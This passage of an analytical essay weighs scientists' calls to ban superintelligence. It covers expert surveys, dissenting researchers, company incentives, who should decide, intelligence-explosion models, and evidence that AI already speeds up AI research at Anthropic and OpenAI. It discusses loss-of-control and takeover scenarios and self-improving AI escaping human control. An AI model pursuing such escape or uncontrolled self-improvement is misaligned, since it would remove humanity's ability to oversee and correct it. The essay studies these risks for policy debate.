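| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener, 1947 | Missiles killing civilians | His own sharing of militarily useful work | No end given | A missile researcher and fellow scientists | Personal refusal |
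| Turing, 1951 | Machines taking control | – | – | A discussion society | Warning only |
| Wiener, 1960 | Fast machines pursuing the wrong purpose | – | – | Scientists | Care |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Loss of human respect; irreversible side effects | Some AI projects, including speech recognition | No end given | Computer scientists | Stop, by conscience |
| Joy, 2000 | Self-replicating technologies in the wrong hands or out of control | Research on the most dangerous technologies | No end given | Scientists and the public | Stop, with inspections |
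| Rees, 2003 | Catastrophe through error or terror | – | – | The public and scientists | Warning and care |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014 | Superhuman AI beyond anyone's control | – | – | Newspaper readers and researchers | Care |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop |
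| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | – | – | Nobody named | Warning only |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Disempowerment, loss of control, extinction | Developing superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Nobody named | Stop |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Runaway progress, lost oversight, concentrated power | Nothing outright; possible limits on speed | As evidence requires | Policymakers | Pacing |
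| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | Connecting cyber-capable models to outside networks by default | Until safer standards exist | AI organisations and governments | Care |

Four of the twelve texts ask for some kind of research to be off limits, not counting Wiener's refusal, which bound only himself. Weizenbaum and Joy wanted scientists to leave certain work alone indefinitely. The pause letter would have stopped a specific activity at once, for a limited time. The 2025 statement would prohibit something nobody had yet done until two conditions were met. These requests differ too much to be treated as a single demand that scientists have been making since 1947.

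Hinton and Bengio both signed the extinction statement, the Statement on Superintelligence and the two texts of autumn 2026. Both also joined a September 2025 call for international red lines on AI, which Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Bengio supported the 2023 pause, but Hinton declined to.

Hinton's refusal to sign in 2023 does not strictly contradict his signature in 2025. The 2023 signatories asked laboratories to stop what they were doing within days, and he didn't believe China would follow. The later statement sets no date and could cover an international ban that also binds China. But he had told interviewers that he didn't think people could stop the progress, and a prohibition on superintelligence requires someone to stop it at some point. Either he became more hopeful about that, or he came to think the attempt was worth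 making even if it would probably fail.

The milder requests of 2026 are also compatible with a prohibition. Someone who wants superintelligence banned can still want better containment and reporting in the meantime, and a government would need much the same information to enforce a ban as to enforce a speed limit. But a speed limit and a ban can't both be the final policy. With only a speed limit, a company that met the safety requirements could build superintelligence without the public's agreement, which the prohibition in the 2025 statement would make illegal.

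## How much weight the scientists' judgement deserves

The extinction statement of 2023 gave no argument for its conclusion. Officials and journalists took its 22 words seriously because of who had signed them. Most people have to judge warnings about AI in much the same way, since they can't check the technical case for themselves. It makes sense to defer to the scientists if four things are true:

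1. They understand the systems they are warning about.
2. They agree with one another.
3. They have no motive to exaggerate.
4. Their competence extends to deciding what governments should do.

### Building a system and predicting what it will do

Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks learn about as well as anyone alive. But they have no superintelligent system to study, and nobody can fully explain the models that developers have already built. Hinton admits that this leaves him little to go on. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

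Understanding how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, and Hinton has conceded he spoke too broadly.

Experts are more reliable when they report what they don't know how to do. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported. He also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His admission deserves far more trust than his percentage, because he would probably know if his colleagues had a plan, but he has no record of past superintelligent systems to base the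 odds on.

### How far AI researchers agree

Supporters of a prohibition often say that the field agrees with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites, among other evidence, a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

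Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran that survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 18,500 people. They offered $50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers would not be especially likely to reply. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

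The 38% figure comes from a question in which respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5% and the mean 9%. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

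| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

A newer wave appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though the team had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, puts the response rate at 10%. The median answer to the question about future AI advances doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to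 10% once just over half of them give 10% or more. In the new wave, 51% did so across the three questions together.

Surveys show that most AI researchers take the danger seriously. In 2023 a majority put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at 5% or more, and 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority. But 68% also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and no majority favoured slowing down, let alone prohibition. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

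Opinion may have shifted since, but the newest evidence is thin. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the trade publication Cybernews in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted the most advanced AI slowed. The survey had only 103 respondents.

Because response rates were low, worried people may have been overrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the large survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also means that many of the estimates come from people who had barely considered the question. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with ideas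 from AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, though 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth.

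The interviewees disagreed more about what to do. They split over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One objection was that the more precisely anyone defines such a limit, the less it matches the danger that prompted it. But almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

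Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. The figure of 20 in 25 can't be applied to AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. They say they are not claiming a consensus.

### What the probabilities can show

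A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% is reporting how strongly they believe it will happen. There are no past cases to count, as there are for car crashes, and no accepted theory for calculating the odds, as there is for asteroid strikes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a democratic government needs a better reason than these estimates to restrict people's freedom.

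The survey answers partly support them. Researchers asked about extinction from AI by any route gave a median probability of 5%, while those asked only about extinction through loss of control gave 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Their forecasts of progress were inconsistent too. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events.

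Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but argues that a government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is guessing about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She also points out that the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried. The surveys can't establish that the true risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. They also don't show how much a ban would reduce the risk, because respondents weren't asked. It is also unclear what outcome respondents were judging, since Grace suspects that many had something other than literal extinction in mind.

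Researchers have sometimes expected too little of AI. In 2023 they thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve long-standing open problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) noted that by September 2026 AI systems were already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The group's median forecasts of 2025 scores on tests of AI research were mostly accurate. So people who worry about AI do not seem to do so because they overestimate it, though someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about extinction.

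### What the dissenters dispute

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI by well-known figures range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of these figures are estimates of the chance of extinction, while others cover any permanent loss of human power.

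LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that the most common reaction among AI researchers to such "prophecies of doom is face palming", according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. He was partly right about his colleagues: in that autumn's survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But most respondents also gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance.

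LeCun disputes both how dangerous advanced AI is and how soon it will arrive. He argues that language models lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Language models' recent progress in mathematics and software has weakened his case about their limits, but his point about domination does not depend on those limits. The usual reply to that point is that a machine with no wish to dominate might still seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

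Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, mostly disputes how near the danger is and how to respond to it. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He called the six-month pause a terrible idea, and he would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than the underlying technology. The Mars comparison is weaker now that several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, but his preference for regulating uses doesn't depend on how far away superintelligence is.

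Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that the usual account of the danger makes sense. In that account, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity carries out a badly worded instruction to the letter. Mitchell argues that intelligence is closely tied to common sense and an understanding of other people, so such a machine would grasp what its makers meant. Her objection is strong against this scenario, but weaker against the fear that a system might understand what people want and still pursue something else.

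Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is powerful but call it a "normal technology", one that will spread through the economy over decades and leave time to adapt. They mainly reject the remedy, because they fear that concentrating AI in a few supervised companies would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's defences.

These critics hold differing views, as do the people warning about advanced AI. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about policy and still agree with Hinton's 10% estimate.

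### Who gains from alarm

Ng has accused large AI companies of stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their smaller, open-source competitors. Others made a similar complaint when Sam Altman proposed licensing in 2023. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), they thought licences could in practice give a handful of firms a monopoly.

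The charge returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI described their own models as dangerous while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, listed what they might gain, including public favour, new capital and influence over the rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

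Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month after three years of research there and at OpenAI, makes the opposite charge. He wrote that many executives soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed publicly that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

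Both charges could be true, because regulators may trust a company that sounds cautious, while investors want to hear about growth. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic called the way each Claude model helps build the next a "virtuous cycle" and a potential competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The company has warned elsewhere that self-improving AI systems could escape human control.

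The large survey suggests that alarm is not mainly marketing, since people with nothing to sell do not seem much calmer. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on, yet its median was still 5% in one wave and 10% in the next. Hinton's decision to leave Google is also hard to explain as marketing. Academics may have reasons to keep quiet. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding.

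Almost everyone in the debate has a stake in it, though. Bengio runs a nonprofit that raises money to develop safer AI, and campaigning groups need donors. LeCun worked for Meta for years before starting his own AI company, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. These interests are a reason to check what they say, but don't show that it is false.

### Warners who also build

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings about the technology, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Mint reports that in February Anthropic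 dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and that the Center alleges the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, but also Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. Some signatories want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down, so the signatures can't be counted as support for restraint.

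Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it has long had an answer to such criticism. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company's view that safety research requires building the most advanced models and can't be done on paper. Its staff also believe that less responsible developers would otherwise lead. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reported that in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outsiders to evaluate models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety that year, but gave it only a C+.

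Developers can believe that a technology is dangerous and still build it without contradicting themselves, if they think others would build it less carefully. This argument is also very convenient, since every competitor can use it and all of them make money by acting on it. Marks himself cited commercial incentives, along with the race, as a reason developers carry on.

None of this makes Anthropic's warning false. The charge of recklessness depends on the warning being true, because racing to build self-improving AI is reckless only if such AI is dangerous. The company's conduct is a better argument against letting it decide how much risk is acceptable than against the warning itself.

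### Who should decide

A toxicologist can tell a town how much a chemical in its water raises the risk of cancer. But the town should decide whether to accept that risk in return for the factory's jobs, and the toxicologist has one vote like everyone else. Superintelligence raises the same kind of question on a much larger scale. A ban might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay cures for people who are ill now. Scientists can't work out how to weigh these outcomes from their knowledge of how neural networks learn.

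Policy also depends on facts outside computer science. Hinton declined to sign the pause letter because he thought China would not stop. That was a political forecast, and a diplomat's would have deserved at least as much weight. Scientists can still rule some policies out. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a law that lets companies build one only if they can control it is effectively a ban until somebody learns how.

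The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence reflects part of this by making public support a condition for lifting the ban. People who would bear a risk have a strong claim to be asked about it first. Polls suggest Americans are uneasy about AI, though few polls cover superintelligence itself.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow"; the other option was "about right". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, though that answer commits them to very little. In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw a moderate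 risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults directly about superhuman AI in an autumn 2025 poll. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI now, a figure that combines people who would wait until it is proved safe and controllable with people who would never allow it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition.

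By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, because a person can want ordinary AI to continue and superintelligence to wait. But a politician could cite one as public support for a ban, or the other as public support for slowing development. Both pollsters surveyed only Americans, although most of the people who would live with the decision are outside the United States.

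## Whether AI progress has an upper limit

A prohibition on superintelligence is unnecessary if AI levels off at about the ability of a good human expert. But if AI can quickly go far beyond that, governments may have little time to act once they notice it happening.

People who call AI "unbounded" may mean that AI systems could drive further progress by building better AI systems. They may instead mean that nobody could reliably contain a very capable system. Or they may mean that the harm, unlike that of a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, might have no limit short of human extinction. These are separate claims. AI systems could build better ones while people stayed in control, and people could lose control of a system that never improved itself. Neither self-improvement nor loss of control leads to extinction without further steps, which are part of the argument for a prohibition.

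Physical limits apply to any AI system. Chips need electricity and give off heat, signals cannot travel faster than light, and factories can make only so many chips a year. The important question for policy is whether progress will stop near human level or only far above it. A limit near human level would be surprising, because the human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and later programs kept improving until no human could compete with them. However, much of research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that chess has.

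### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, published the classic argument for self-feeding progress in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs roughly as follows:

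1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and so on.
5. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which is more than his premises support. As Ord points out, Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. That step is also the weakest, because a machine that can improve on itself may not improve by much. Suppose one machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, with each gain half the last. No later machine would be more than about 21% better than the first. Good also doesn't address how long each generation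 takes, and if each took ten years, progress would be too slow to call an explosion.

### A workforce that builds its own successors

In the version that Chan and colleagues put forward, the machines need only be about as good at AI research as human experts, because a company can run many copies of them. As these automated researchers improve, the company can do more research, which produces still better automated researchers. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind a model. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing.

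Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's models do.

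To work out whether the loop would speed up or peter out, they use an equation that economists apply to innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for the quality of AI software, dA/dt for how fast it is rising, and E for the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

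As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, better software means more research labour from the same computers, so Chan and colleagues set E equal to A multiplied by a constant. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises every time the software improves, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. If λ is smaller, the software still gets better, but each further doubling takes longer than the one before.

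The returns to research effort, r, is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1+λ−β, so his values are not comparable, although his threshold is also 1.)

### Tenfold faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the value of r. Its central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

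Recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 8.5 doublings, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

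The result depends heavily on r. The first row below is Chan and colleagues' example, and the other two rows repeat the arithmetic with lower values of r.

| r | λ and β | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 1.40 and 1.01 | About 17 months | About 11 times today's |
| 1.0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | About 40 months | Same as today's |
| 0.7 | 0.70 and 1.00 | About 107 months | About a sixth of today's |

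The historical data do not rule out the bottom row. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r in three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies entirely above 1.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is also surprising. In the standard theory, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would multiply its output by more than two and a half, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research. If λ is capped at 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. This isn't a rival forecast, since a fresh estimate with that cap would probably change β as well, but it shows how heavily the 17-month figure depends on the uncertain value of λ.

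The supplement to their paper lists other weaknesses. The equation leaves out shortages of compute or data. Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it can run them. Because their data come from years when compute was growing fast, they may have attributed to software some gains that came from bigger computers, which would make r too high. They also measured research labour by the number of people publishing in a subfield, which could bias the result either way. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting researchers may miss the value of a few exceptionally good ones. Both omissions would make r too low.

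Nine doublings would also make the software about 500 times better on the same computers, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. If the doublings kept getting shorter forever, the infinite series would take only about 19 months, and A would then be infinite. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, so the equation is at best a guide to the early part of an explosion.

### What could slow the loop

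**Diminishing returns.** In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the rate of progress has taken more and more researchers as they used up the easier ideas. AI research could escape this pattern only if its own progress supplied the extra researchers. On balance, the estimates of r suggest that it would, but with the uncertainty just described.

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Companies would then train larger models and need larger experiments. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results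 from much smaller experiments, but they don't know how far such predictions can go.

OpenAI's experience offers evidence on both sides. In a survey for its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, researchers said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, so for now they seem to value the agents more than a substantial share of their compute. But the company has also said that compute could matter more as other obstacles shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A researcher with a thousand agents but only enough compute for ten experiments would probably be less willing to give up compute.

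The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly worked around this by having models learn from many attempts that a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change some training code and see whether the resulting model improves. Biology suits it less well because laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. Using AI to improve AI might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research and mathematics long before it produces superintelligence.

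**Tasks that resist automation.** If AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, conclude that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing fast enough. They model several sectors in which research in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The paper isn't independent support for Chan and colleagues, because Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both papers. It also does not establish which tasks will stay difficult to automate, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on that.

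**Long training runs.** Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, so most of the gains would have to come without a new full-length run. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. It is unknown how much either would help.

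Ord examines this last difficulty more closely than the economists do. He uses "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one system to an improved successor. He proves that growth could become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrank quickly towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice. But progress could still accelerate for a while as automation shortened each round, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. The absence of infinite growth might make little difference to a society living through such progress.

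### Where progress might level off

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. They don't know how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several places where it might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips may stop improving long before computers reach the limits set by physics, and neural networks may be a poor design compared with something nobody has invented. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down. Progress could also stall even earlier because of a flaw in the system that started it.

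Some of these limits could lie near human level, particularly the shortage of data for skills that people learn by doing. But even if systems never surpassed a good human researcher, a company could still run millions of them at once. Together, they could change the world about as much as a superintelligence would, though they might never meet the strict definition of one.

It is hard even to measure how close AI is to a ceiling. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will handle tasks that take a human several months. Ord points out that even an infinite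 score would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system could still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence so far on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from inside the companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though that estimate was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

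METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The employees answered without much thought, and doing some tasks 12 times faster doesn't make a whole company 12 times faster. METR also warned that its own index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

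Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

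METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following year. An extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) shows that METR wasn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

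A doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from much better tools, and the two would look alike at this stage. Ord concludes from the mathematics that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of growth whether a process will explode. The equation with r also describes a company where AI does all of the research, and no company has reached that point yet.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) and Chan and colleagues. But the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company found no research task in which Claude worked entirely on its own. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research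 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the gain may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over.

OpenAI also asked where the ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who handled the initial stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one said that Codex had supplied key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial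 ya completan casi la* (2026). One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part of research those figures mostly leave out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for such a conference without seeing the original. The original papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing a submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

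The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the human researchers' own, but dismissed them after tests on small, artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats rather than better experiments. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

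Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the investigators, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are well known for doubting that an explosion is near. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have influenced them, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them to reduce that risk. A more serious problem is that both companies have released stronger models since the tests.

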